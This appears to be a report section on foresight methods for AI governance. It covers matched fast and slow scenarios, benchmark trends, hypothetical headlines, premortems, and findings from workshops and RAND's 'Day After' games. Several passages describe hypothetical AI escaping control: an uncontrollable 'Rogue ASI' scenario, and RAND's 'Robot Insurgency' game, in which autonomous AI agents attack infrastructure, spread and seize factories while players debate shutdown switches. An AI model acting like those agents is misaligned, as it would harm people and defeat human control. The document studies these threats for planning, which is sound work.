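A second, smaller pair of scenarios can show whether suddenness alone would break a commitment. The table gives the results for the 60-day promise if only 5,000 workers lose their jobs.

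| Jobs lost | Over three years | In three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Kept: about 140 workers a month | Kept: the colleges admit everyone in about 50 days |
| 90,000 | Kept: 2,500 workers a month | Broken: the last workers wait about 30 months |

The promise holds under a small shock or a large gradual change, and fails only when the change is both large and sudden. A workshop that compared 5,000 jobs lost over three years with 90,000 lost in three weeks would have found the failure but couldn't have explained it, because the two scenarios differ in both size and speed.

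The date of the shock also affects the total time workers spend unemployed. Suppose nobody finds new work during the three years. If the three weeks of redundancies come at the start, the workers spend about twice as many months unemployed in total as in the gradual scenario. If the redundancies come at the very end, the workers spend hardly any months unemployed. Putting the shock in the middle makes the totals equal.

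The organisers should leave people's reactions out of the scenarios. Ninety thousand redundancies in three weeks could cause a political crisis that 2,500 a month would not. Such a crisis would be an effect of the suddenness, so if the organisers write it into the scenario, they decide in advance part of what the workshop is meant to find out.

Gradual change also gives a government time to fix its plan. Participants should first judge each commitment as it is worded, then note separately whether its owner could have changed it in time. Otherwise some groups will assume the commitment was fixed and others won't.

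The hardest part is finding a believable cause that could produce the same change either gradually or suddenly. In the example, the cause could be a software company that supplies most of the country's call centres and moves them to its AI system either client by client or in a single update. Some shocks, such as an assassination, can't happen gradually, so the organisers have to accept a looser match and record what else differs between the two scenarios.

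### Sudden by one measure and steady by another

Whether a scenario counts as sudden also depends on what is measured. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to the Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation reported a score of 62.7% on 3 September. Judged by this benchmark alone, AI would seem to have gone from near-total failure to solid success in about six months.

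The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. The best score on the index rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and the start of September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. GPT-6 Astra transformed the ARC-AGI-3 results but was only slightly ahead of the trend on Epoch's index.

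Even the ARC-AGI-3 scores look steadier when expressed as odds. If each score is treated as a success rate, the odds of success were about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September, roughly tripling every month in both intervals. Three scores from different companies' models can't establish a trend, but they show how steady growth in the odds can look like a jump on a scale from 0 to 100%.

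The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, which the Foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI. A monitoring team that changed harnesses between two readings could report a 37-point jump when the model had not changed.

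A scenario should describe the speed of whatever the plan's commitment depends on, so none of these measures suits every plan. A commitment to review safety rules when ARC-AGI-3 scores pass 50% would have come due between late July and early September, whereas the due date of a commitment tied to the index could have been predicted fairly well. For a promise to retrain workers, the number of jobs lost each month matters more than either measure.

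### Machine-generated scenarios

A workshop has time for only a few scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues object that the usual output is three to five, so some futures get no attention. They add that experts bring their own biases and that organisers can't repeat the whole exercise whenever conditions change.

The program Polyscene searches for stories automatically. An analyst describes the actors, what they want, which actions they can take and under what conditions. The analyst also chooses the drivers and limits the number of events in a story. Polyscene then finds one chain of events for each combination of driver values reachable within that limit.

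The main test had 15 drivers, one for each possible pair among six countries, and each driver recorded whether that pair was at war. This allows 32,768 combinations, of which Polyscene could reach eight within a limit of five events. It reached three combinations in each of four further tests on shipping routes. A workshop could have written that many stories by hand, but it could not have shown that the rules allowed no others.

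Abdelwahed and colleagues evaluated Polyscene by giving it the state of the world on 1 January 2021 and comparing its stories with the next five years. Five pairs of countries went to war in at least one story, and three of those pairs did fight: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every story fought. Someone picking five pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But a well-informed person in 2021 would have done much better than chance, and the researchers wrote their rules after the wars had begun. They present the result as an illustration, not an independent test. They did not compare Polyscene's stories with those of a workshop.

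Polyscene is also poorly suited to testing suddenness. It counts events rather than days, so a late delivery is one event however long the delay. It treats two routes to the same outcome as duplicates, so it would discard one scenario from any matched pair. In the war test, its rules allowed a major attack only after one of the two countries had put pressure on the other, which excludes an attack without build-up.

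*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) replaces human experts with a single language model, which plays five specialists discussing Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The simulated specialists agree on 15 factors with three possible states each, then score how strongly each state of one factor hinders or supports each state of another, from −3 to 3. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total support from the other factors.

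Suppose, in an invented case, that strict climate policy supports a strong electricity grid by 2 points and low public acceptance hinders it by 1. The strong grid then has a total of 1, and if a weak grid has 0, a scenario with strict policy, low acceptance and a strong grid passes the check for that factor. Ross and Ross add two kinds of random disturbance:

- **Structural shocks** alter the influence scores. If the 2 becomes 1.5 and the −1 becomes −1.6, the strong grid's total falls to −0.1 and the weak grid takes its place.
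- **Dynamic shocks** leave the influence scores alone and alter the totals as the scenario unfolds. Part of each disturbance carries over into the next period.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulations. Ten more simulated people, representing groups such as industry, consumers and trade unions, helped choose one pathway from the results.

These "shocks" are random errors and disturbances, not the abrupt events that a stress test needs. The simulation moves in five-year steps, so it can't distinguish a change that takes three weeks from one that takes three years. Before the final choice, the procedure also screens out large jumps that lack a credible story. Ross and Ross acknowledge that the method doesn't model a break in how the whole system works. They offer it as a proof of concept that has not been peer reviewed, and they report no comparison with a panel of real experts. Since one model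 plays every expert, the experts may share the same blind spots even when they argue.

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, compared simulated participants with people. They gave six copies of a language model different attitudes to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic, and had each complete a futures wheel about four products. These were a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. A typical run produced between 27 and 47 distinct risks to society, depending on the product.

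The researchers also asked 42 experts and 42 laypeople to complete futures wheels online, some with optional AI help. Without help, the experts came up with 7 to 17 risks per product and the laypeople with 14 to 20. Other experts, who did not know where the risks came from, judged 93% of the simulated participants' risks to be systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society, compared with as few as 12% of the human participants' risks for one product. But they judged the human risks more likely and more severe. The simulated participants therefore covered a broader range of risks, but not necessarily the ones that matter most to a plan.

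This is the closest any of the three projects came to a comparison with a real workshop, but it still differs considerably from one. All 84 people worked alone, without the mixed groups that Andersen's team found best for tracing consequences. They listed risks but did not judge whether anyone could keep a commitment. When Fröhling and colleagues showed the simulated participants' lists to seven senior specialists, the specialists found the lists broad but added 19 missing risks. One was that a child might tell only the toy about being abused, and the information might never reach a school or the police.

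## What are hypothetical headlines for, and how are they used?

A hypothetical headline is an invented news headline with a future date that presents an event as having already happened, for example "Ministry bans AI tutors from primary schools", dated 3 May 2031. It is meant to make participants picture what they would do on the first morning after such an event, because they can read a four-page scenario and agree with all of it without doing so.

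Organisers use hypothetical headlines in two ways. In one, participants write the headlines, then work backwards to identify possible causes and early signs, and sometimes develop a new plan. In the other, the facilitator presents the headlines as news and asks each participant what they would do that day and whether an earlier commitment still binds them. The second use suits a stress test better because it starts from an existing plan.

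### Writing a headline and reasoning back

In the simple version that UNDP's *Foresight Manual* (2018) describes, participants describe or draw the front page of a newspaper on a given future date, with its main headlines. The facilitator then leads a discussion of why those events might happen, or what might happen instead. In a variant called "day in life", participants follow one imagined person through a typical day in the future. UNDP recommends the technique for uncovering people's assumptions and hopes, and lists it among the methods used in foresight projects for Cabo Verde and Lesotho.

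Reasoning back from a hypothetical headline resembles backcasting, where a group starts with a desirable future and works backwards to the events and signals that led to it. UNDP warns against treating backcasting as ordinary planning in reverse, because the aim is to understand how the situation could develop. In a stress test, the group can instead start with a future that nobody wants.

Saenen, Hermans and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Desirable Futures*, give a fuller procedure. They ran two workshops on education policy, each with ten teacher educators and policymakers:

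1. Each participant writes headlines alone, set five to ten years ahead.
2. Each group chooses the headline that best reflects its vision.
3. The group draws up a timeline of how that future came about.
4. The groups present their headlines and timelines to everyone and discuss what they have in common.

In one headline, the 2030 round of PISA, the international school tests, no longer showed significant differences by social background or migration. In another, cooking classes became compulsory for boys and engineering classes for girls. That headline caused both laughter and a politically charged discussion. Participants in the first workshop also imagined a future of growing social segregation and used it to design a better one. One of them remarked, "We just have to do the opposite."

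Saenen and colleagues count this move from disaster to remedy as a strength of the method. But it stops too early for a governance plan, because the opposite of segregation is a goal and not yet a commitment that anyone could test.

Participants found the method approachable, and one called it a safe way to discover what colleagues were thinking. Saenen and colleagues also conclude that it effectively engages diverse people, including underrepresented groups. Their evidence doesn't support that, because the participants were all education professionals and the researchers collected no detailed demographic data. They also had no comparison group, so the lively discussion may have come from good facilitation or an interesting subject.

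Superbloom's *Future Headlines* describes a version that takes about 20 minutes and needs at least four participants. The facilitator prepares one positive and one negative scenario and three dates, for instance three, six and nine months away. If there is time, participants add where the headline would appear, who would talk about it and what the fallout would be. The near dates make this version more useful for commitments, because the people who made a promise will probably still be in their jobs nine months later, while few of them will be in ten years.

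### Reacting to a headline

The second use is common in role-play games. Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* is a player's account of *The Great Panic*, a game about a zombie outbreak. Each team represents a government or a bloc such as the European Union, and every turn opens with a feed of dated headlines. The teams negotiate with each other and announce their actions, an AI system decides what happens, and the next feed reports the results.

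The first feed had seven items, dated 25 and 26 January 2030, about the collapse of order in Karachi, an outbreak in Albuquerque and a dangerous viral stunt in Bucharest. The player representing the United States announced a $3 trillion stimulus for states that accepted federal authority and proposed a joint task force with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. The second feed, dated 2 February, had 14 items. In one, the stimulus faced "turbulence", and in another, the task force had formed. The headlines showed players the consequences of their last decision and set the next problem. In crisis exercises, such headlines are one form of inject.

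A workshop can adapt this sequence to test commitments:

1. The participants write down the exact wording of each commitment before they see any news.
2. The facilitator hands out a headline with a date and a time of day, and everyone reads it in silence.
3. Each participant writes what they would do before the end of that day and whether each commitment binds them, answering "yes", "no" or "can't tell".
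4. The group compares answers, and the facilitator asks follow-up questions.
5. The facilitator issues a second headline, which reports what happened after the group's decisions.
6. Participants say again whether they would keep each commitment.

"Can't tell" is often the most useful answer. If three of the people responsible for a promise can't tell whether it applies, its wording is probably at fault, and the group can fix it without agreeing on how likely the event is.

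### A worked pair

Suppose that a health regulator has made three commitments about AI in hospitals:

- It will review its rules if reported incidents rise by more than 25% in a year.
- It will suspend any AI product that endangers patients within 24 hours.
- It will publish what it knows about any serious incident within 72 hours.

The facilitator has two invented headlines, both dated 13 March 2029: "AI incidents in hospitals rise for fourth year running" and "AI agent disables hospital network overnight". An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions on its own. The group asks the same four questions about each headline.

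| Question | Fourth yearly rise | Overnight outage |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns first? | The regulator's statisticians, weeks before publication | The hospitals' night staff, hours before the regulator |
| Who may act? | The regulator's board, at its next meeting | Hospital managers can disconnect their own systems; only the regulator's director can suspend a product |
| What is verified? | The number of reports | That the systems are down |
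| Which promise is now costly? | None, because no promise has come due | The promises to suspend and to publish |

If reported incidents rose by 20% in each of the four years, they have more than doubled, from 100 to about 207, without ever triggering a review. The regulator could fix this by comparing each year with the same base year. But the group should also consider how the number of AI systems in use affects the count. If hospitals now use three times as many as they did four years ago, incidents per system have fallen by about 31%, and a review may be less urgent than the headline implies.

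The outage raises different problems. Participants can't tell whether the agent belonged to an attacker or was the hospitals' own scheduling software. If it was an attacker's, there may be no product to suspend. If it was the scheduling software, other hospitals may use the same product to assign beds, so suspending it would spread the disruption. Publishing within 72 hours could also show attackers how to get in before the remaining hospitals have fixed the vulnerability.

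The facilitator then issues a second headline, timed at 4 p.m.: "Supplier admits its software caused hospital outage". The regulator now knows that the suspension promise applies. But the promise doesn't specify whether the 24 hours began when the systems failed at 2 a.m., when the regulator heard about it at 7 a.m. or when the supplier confirmed the cause. If they began at 2 a.m., the regulator has ten hours left.

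These headlines are good at exposing vague wording, but they aren't a matched pair, so they can't isolate the effect of speed.

### Headlines and artefacts in AI governance workshops

A brief search found no AI governance workshop that gave its participants hypothetical headlines. The Washington workshop on AI and jobs came close to the first use, since its participants worked backwards from two futures to actions for 2026, but Partnership on AI doesn't mention headlines in its account of the workshop.

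*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* describes how workshop organisers combined backcasting with historical examples. They thought the history had made the discussion more realistic. They recommended that later workshops start from scenarios written by participants rather than organisers, and that they be designed so that someone can formally evaluate what the history adds. Asking participants to write hypothetical headlines would be an easy way to follow the first recommendation.

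The closest case used objects rather than headlines. An artefact from the future is a physical or visual object that might exist in an imagined future, made to give people something concrete to react to. *Artefacts from the future*, by the foresight organisation SOIF, describes a workshop on AI governance that SOIF ran with the German foundation Körber-Stiftung at the 2021 Paris Peace Forum. Participants discussed the issues and recorded them in design briefs. Two designers made four artefacts overnight, which the participants then used to identify policy options. One was a poster for a "Data Potluck", which invited neighbours to contribute their data to the community as they might bring a dish to a shared meal.

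UNDP describes two related techniques. Organisers can set up a separate room for each scenario, with its own artefacts, or ask participants to play policymakers who live at least ten years in the future and advise people today on a difficult problem.

A poster like the one in Paris can start a good discussion about who should control data, but nobody has to respond to it by the end of the day. The headline format is therefore better for testing a commitment with a deadline. An artefact that requires a reply, such as a letter from a patient's lawyer or a supplier's termination notice, can also test this kind of commitment.

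### Do people think better about an event they treat as certain?

One argument for headlines is that people explain an event more fully when they treat it as certain. Looking back on something that hasn't happened yet is known as prospective hindsight, and the evidence most often cited for it comes from Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). According to Collins, in *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. Although the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, the psychologist Gary Klein later cited the study as showing a 30% improvement in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons".

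The comparison, as Collins describes it, both makes the event certain and moves it from the future into the past. Collins's wording suggests that certainty is the cause. The evidence on time perspective is less clear. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* describes earlier findings as apparently contradictory and tries to reconcile them by proposing that, when people explain an event, how stable they think its causes are changes over time. A facilitator therefore has better reason to state the event as a fact than to worry about its date.

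Klein turned the idea into the premortem. A leader briefs the team on a plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Team members write down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading their reasons aloud, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

The most relevant experiment, by Gallop and colleagues (2016), did measure quality. Collins reports that 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Each team spent 45 minutes on either a premortem or brainstorming. Expert judges scored the results without knowing which technique a team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes. They were also better at identifying the rare, serious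 risks that planners had missed in the real project behind the exercise.

Other experiments measured confidence. In a 2010 study by Veinott and colleagues, which Collins also summarises, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident.

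Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, help to separate the effect of certainty from the effect of failure. They gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed from the control group, and their confidence fell more. Since both imagined outcomes were certain, certainty alone was evidently not enough to make people doubt the plan. A second experiment with 43 students found no significant difference between groups and individuals, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

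*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced their overconfidence, but it also led them to blame more of the failure on causes outside their control, such as bad luck, and didn't make them more likely to try to improve their results.

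The people studied were individuals thinking about sport and personal goals, so officials discussing a public plan may behave differently. But a headline about a cyber-attack also makes it easy for officials to blame an outsider, so after the hospital headline, the facilitator should ask what the regulator itself would have done wrong.

The premortem evidence applies only partly to headlines. In a premortem, participants assume the plan has failed, whereas most headlines describe an event and leave open how the plan performed. Organisers can write the failure into the headline, as in "Regulator missed its own deadline in hospital outage". But this assumes the answer to the workshop's question, so they should show it only after participants have judged the commitment. None of the premortem experiments used headlines, and no trial that isolates the effect of headlines has come to light, though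 one may exist.

### What headlines distort

A headline usually gives an event without its cause, so people guess different causes. One participant may blame criminals for the hospital outage while another blames faulty software, and they can then argue about the suspension promise without noticing that they have different events in mind. The facilitator can ask everyone to write their assumed cause next to their answer, or run the headline twice with a different cause each time.

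A headline can include too much. "AI agent disables hospital network overnight" states as fact a cause that investigators might need weeks to establish. Participants then skip the hours of confusion in which a real regulator would have to make decisions. A more realistic first headline would be "Hospital network down, cause unknown", followed by others that add to it or correct it.

The feeds in *The Great Panic* have some of this untidiness. Wargaming Weekly shows the second feed, in which the Russian state agency TASS reports calm leadership from Russia, the Moscow Times reports a backlash in Moscow, and a leak raises questions about when the outbreak began. The game attributes its items to real newspapers. A workshop would do better to invent the names, because a realistic headline about a hospital attack could mislead people if someone photographed it and posted it online.

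Knowing the outcome also makes it hard to judge what people could have known beforehand. *Hindsight Bias*, a 2012 review, describes this as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event, and mentions evidence from labour disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnoses. The bias may be weaker when participants know the event is fictional, but it is a particular risk when they reason back from a headline to warning signs. A rise in failed logins looks like an obvious warning to someone who has just read about a cyberattack. Before a group adopts such a sign as a trigger, it should check how often the sign has appeared without an attack following.

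Finally, imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Earlier studies had found a similar effect when people explained a hypothetical event, which researchers attributed to the causal links people had built. Carroll proposed the simpler explanation that an event seems more likely once it is easier to imagine.

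This explanation relies on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman had described it five years earlier in *Availability* (1973). A large replication in 2016 confirmed one of their results by asking about 2,900 participants whether certain letters appear more often in the first or the third position in words. The replication supports the general idea but doesn't retest Carroll's experiment.

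Participants who write a headline and then build a timeline for it both imagine the event and explain it, so it may come to seem likelier to them than to participants who only react to a headline. Repetition can strengthen this effect, which is a reason not to spend a whole day on the same hospital scenario. The facilitator can also present an equally detailed headline in which the danger passes, such as "Hospitals stay open after staff stop overnight attack". This may offset the effect, but it could also make both events seem likelier than they are. If the organisers need a probability, they should ask for it before anyone sees a headline, or ask people who didn't attend.

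## What have workshops and games on AI governance found?

Organisers of AI governance exercises rarely test the same proposals against both a gradual future and a sudden one. Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust, which works on the economics of AI, did so at their Washington workshop on 29 and 30 July 2026. Most other organisers have used a single crisis, or several futures that differ in many ways.

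### Slow and Fast futures for work

The workshop's two futures drew partly on the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which sets out four possible paths for AI. The organisers reduced that range to two. Participants split into an American track and a global one, then revised and voted on draft recommendations covering international coordination, public investment, taxation and market structure, and worker power.

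The American groups gave more support to taxing the wealth that AI generates, extending collective bargaining, providing public services that don't depend on having a job, widening unemployment insurance and greatly expanding training. The global groups favoured open-source models trained on local data and in local languages, procurement rules that require impact assessments and worker protections, a say for workers in how AI is built and used, and international data on AI's effects on jobs.

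Partnership on AI summarises these results by track rather than by scenario, and gives no vote counts. The organisers had asked for actions worth starting in 2026 in either the Fast or the Slow future, so a vote presumably meant that a proposal looked useful in both. But a participant could also have voted for a proposal that was vital in the Fast future and merely harmless in the Slow one, and the totals would not distinguish the two kinds of vote.

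Time pressure shaped some of the proposals. The Americans' training proposal relied on existing institutions, community colleges and registered apprenticeships, as did the idea of expanding Medicare and Social Security. Using an existing programme saves the time needed to set one up, but the programme may still be too small.

Training produced the clearest split between the two futures. Americans generally gave it priority in both, while global participants more often thought it suited the Slow future and leaned towards public investment and social protection in the Fast one. Partnership on AI doesn't give their reasons, but the difference in available jobs is a likely one. In the Slow future, people have work with too few hours or unstable pay, and a course may help them get a better job. In the Fast future, jobs disappear faster than employers create new ones, so many people would finish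 their courses without finding work. The Americans may also have had more confidence in their colleges than participants from countries with weaker ones.

Training may not be enough even when people keep their jobs. At an earlier Windfall Trust workshop, at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, more than 40 specialists in economics, technology and public policy discussed a single scenario for 2030. In it, economic growth had nearly doubled, but underemployment had risen from 8% to 14%, and graduates were affected too. The Trust's *Brief #13* reports that participants predicted reskilling wouldn't be enough, unrest would rise and fertility would fall. The harm in that scenario is mostly too little work, as in the Slow future, so the global participants may have been too optimistic about how much training would help in the Slow future.

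The dispute over automatic triggers was mainly about whether governments would set one up before a crisis. It would also be hard to choose what condition should activate a trigger. US employers blamed AI for more than 100,000 layoffs in the first half of 2026, nearly double the total for 2025, but Partnership on AI notes a dispute over whether some were using AI as cover for earlier overhiring. The Windfall Trust says employers attributed about 40% of layoffs in May to AI, compared with 4.5% in 2025, although total payrolls grew that month. A trigger based on employers' stated reasons could have activated in May, while one based on falling employment would not have.

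Many participants left worried that the measures they had discussed would be too small for the Fast future. The vote could not show whether they were right, because it only ranked the proposals against each other, and even the most popular one might be inadequate. To test this, a group would have to estimate what each proposal could achieve, such as how many people a wider unemployment scheme could support and for how long.

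Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes a similar experience with a more extreme scenario, in which AI could effectively replace every job by 2030. Participants arrived with ideas for unemployment insurance, a universal basic income and retraining, and left asking what human participation in the economy is for. Fathom suggests this shift may be the exercise's most important insight, but it is of limited use to a ministry that still has to decide what to pay people in the first month.

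In Washington, several Americans opposed government ownership stakes in leading AI companies, and participants in the global track were wary of loans for countries already in debt. Global participants objected most strongly to pausing AI agents already in use to review their effects. They thought it made more sense to deal with risks before deployment, through design and regulation.

The Windfall Trust plans to publish a fuller version of the two scenarios in autumn 2026, and Partnership on AI plans to follow it with recommendations by the end of the year.

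### National security in Ottawa

Government officials did take part in an earlier workshop in Ottawa, on 26 March 2025. Its roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran the workshop with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Participants received a background paper in advance and spent a day on five scenarios for 2030.

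In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe scenarios that vary in how capable AI becomes, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. They match each scenario to a possible response.

| Scenario | Main danger | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall: today's level, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
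| Precarious Precipice: advanced AI, short of human level | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition: two or more controllable superintelligences | War | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower: one controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
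| Rogue ASI: superintelligence that nobody can control | A threat to humanity's existence | Cooperate internationally to prevent its development |

A government can't simply do everything in the right-hand column. Promoting AI adoption is the response to a stall, but if AI keeps improving, rapid adoption might lead to people losing their role in decisions. However, Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that countries that adopt too little AI could decline economically and militarily.

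The workshop's recommendations suggest combining the two. Governments would promote reliable AI tools in general but identify areas where they may need to limit adoption, such as nuclear launch decisions and critical infrastructure. They could also set thresholds, such as a limit on the share of tasks AI has taken over. A threshold could become a trigger once someone chose a number and gave an agency the power to act on it.

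None of the five scenarios is a good example of slow social change. Even in the one where AI stops improving in 2026, Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect existing systems to transform the economy as they spread over the following years. They also suggest that a global cyber event could cause the stall, so the scenario with the least technical progress could begin with a shock.

The workshop's main conclusion is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including human-level or superintelligent AI within five years. Three of the five scenarios assume superintelligence by 2030, and the organisers chose the set to draw attention to neglected risks. The workshop can therefore support claims about what a government would need if superintelligence arrived, but participants did not test whether it would arrive by 2030.

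The most ambitious recommendation is that nobody should develop human-level AI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process finds the global risk tolerable. It sets a goal without specifying who would run the process or what would happen to a country that went ahead, and Canada could not enforce it alone. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recognise this and propose that other governments lay the groundwork for agreements that the leading AI powers could join later.

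### Europe in 2045

*Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-day workshop run by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Fifteen outside experts and six CEPS staff explored how Europe could build a strong AI sector by 2045. The experts filled out the scenario sketches they had received by writing "headlines from 2045", a technique rarely used in AI governance workshops.

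One group worked on world politics and research funding, and the other on AI capabilities and jobs. Each group then checked the logic of the other's scenarios, marking consistent elements with blue dots and apparent fallacies with red dots. Several scenarios changed after this review. In one, the experts had expected weak states to compete for the attention of technology companies at international meetings. They added a version in which international coordination strengthened governments and let them enforce their rules.

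CEPS researchers picked two combined futures for the second day. In one, countries coordinate their rules, companies lead research, and AI improves exponentially and automates many jobs. In the other, the world is divided, governments lead research, and AI improves more slowly and mainly assists workers. Mixed groups worked backwards from each future to the policies Europe would need. They found this difficult because they had to work within a future they had not chosen as desirable.

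Aires Gomes and colleagues conclude that Europe's competitiveness will depend less on technological speed than on its institutions' ability to govern AI. They name procurement, worker participation and evidence-based adaptation as foundations in both futures. The comparison is weak evidence about speed because the futures differ in four drivers at once and both groups worked from the same list of policy questions. Still, the global track in Washington also supported procurement standards and a voice for workers. Neither exercise tested whether a public buyer could rewrite its contracts during a shock.

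### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND's Infinite Potential games start with a crisis. They concern advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that often means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain this approach in *Infinite Potential*. They think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to manage mainly through rules made in advance, so policy will more likely develop in response to crises. The Washington participants who doubted automatic triggers held a similar view. But Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues say a government can still prepare contingency plans, and the games are meant to identify which ones it needs.

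A typical game takes two hours, and the ten to 16 players need no preparation:

1. The players take the roles of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In some other games, players speak from their own experience.
2. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.
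3. The players discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared and recommend a response.
4. A second briefing makes the crisis worse or takes it in an unexpected direction, and the players respond again.
5. They look back at their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards to what could have prevented the crisis or reduced the damage.

A notetaker records what the players needed to know, which capabilities they wanted and which response plans, or "playbooks", they thought someone should write. RAND then compares the notes from several runs. The games are better at finding gaps than at testing existing commitments, because players don't start with a list of commitments and mark which ones failed.

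The "Robot Insurgency" scenario has been run four times, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and have begun to take over factories.

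The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected, and the options conflicted.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| An uncontrolled AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

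A government that mobilised against China in the first week would find it very hard to ask for deep cooperation in the second. The players therefore wanted much faster ways to trace an attack. They also looked for actions that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. These actions are robust because they don't depend on knowing who the attacker is, which takes the longest to establish.

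Players in all four runs wanted to shut down systems that might be infected, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies that make and run them, including some abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, because an attacker might disable a software switch. In two runs, players worried that putting such switches in many products could threaten security and civil rights.

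Smith and colleagues counted 17 current or former government principals or staff among the 50 participants, and the others were analysts. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, compared with only one of the 12 people in the third. The need to identify the attacker came up in every run, so it doesn't seem to depend on whether the participants were officials or analysts. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which makes finer comparisons between the groups unreliable.

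### RAND's larger sets of games

RAND has since published findings from larger sets of games, some of which probably overlap.

| Subject | Games | Dates | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of technical control, economic stability and social legitimacy | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society; Cyber Surprise; European Energy; Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula; Remote Control |
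| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Games held in Europe or with European scenarios |
| Societal warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Societal Warfare |
| Economic and social effects | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society |

The sets add up to 76 games, but some games may be counted more than once. RAND's loss-of-control set includes games using the Business and Civil Society scenario, which also appears in the economic set for an overlapping period. The loss-of-control set also includes a European energy scenario, and RAND's European set covers games from some of the same months. There could be as few as 37 different games if the sets overlap as much as the dates and scenarios allow. A finding that appears in two sets may therefore come from one discussion.

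Each of these counts covers only part of the series. Girven, who works on the games at RAND, had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours.

The economic games are the most relevant to the Washington workshop. RAND's report on these games, *Infinite Potential*, says players in nearly every one warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining, unemployment insurance or job programmes could respond. Players also warned that the response could be hard to fund, because if output grows while employment falls, income tax revenue shrinks just as more people need public money. This would weaken a commitment to fund benefits from taxes on wages, even if the benefit office could process every claim on time.

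The paper recommends real-time monitoring of the labour market and emergency fiscal tools that legislators authorise in advance and that take effect once displacement passes a threshold. These tools resemble the triggers that divided the Washington participants. The recommendation doesn't answer the political objection, because players wanting such a tool in a crisis doesn't show that legislators would vote for one beforehand. The players found no easy answer on competition with China, since faster adoption could worsen unrest at home, while with slower adoption the United States could lose economic and political ground. The Ottawa workshop left governments with a similar choice.

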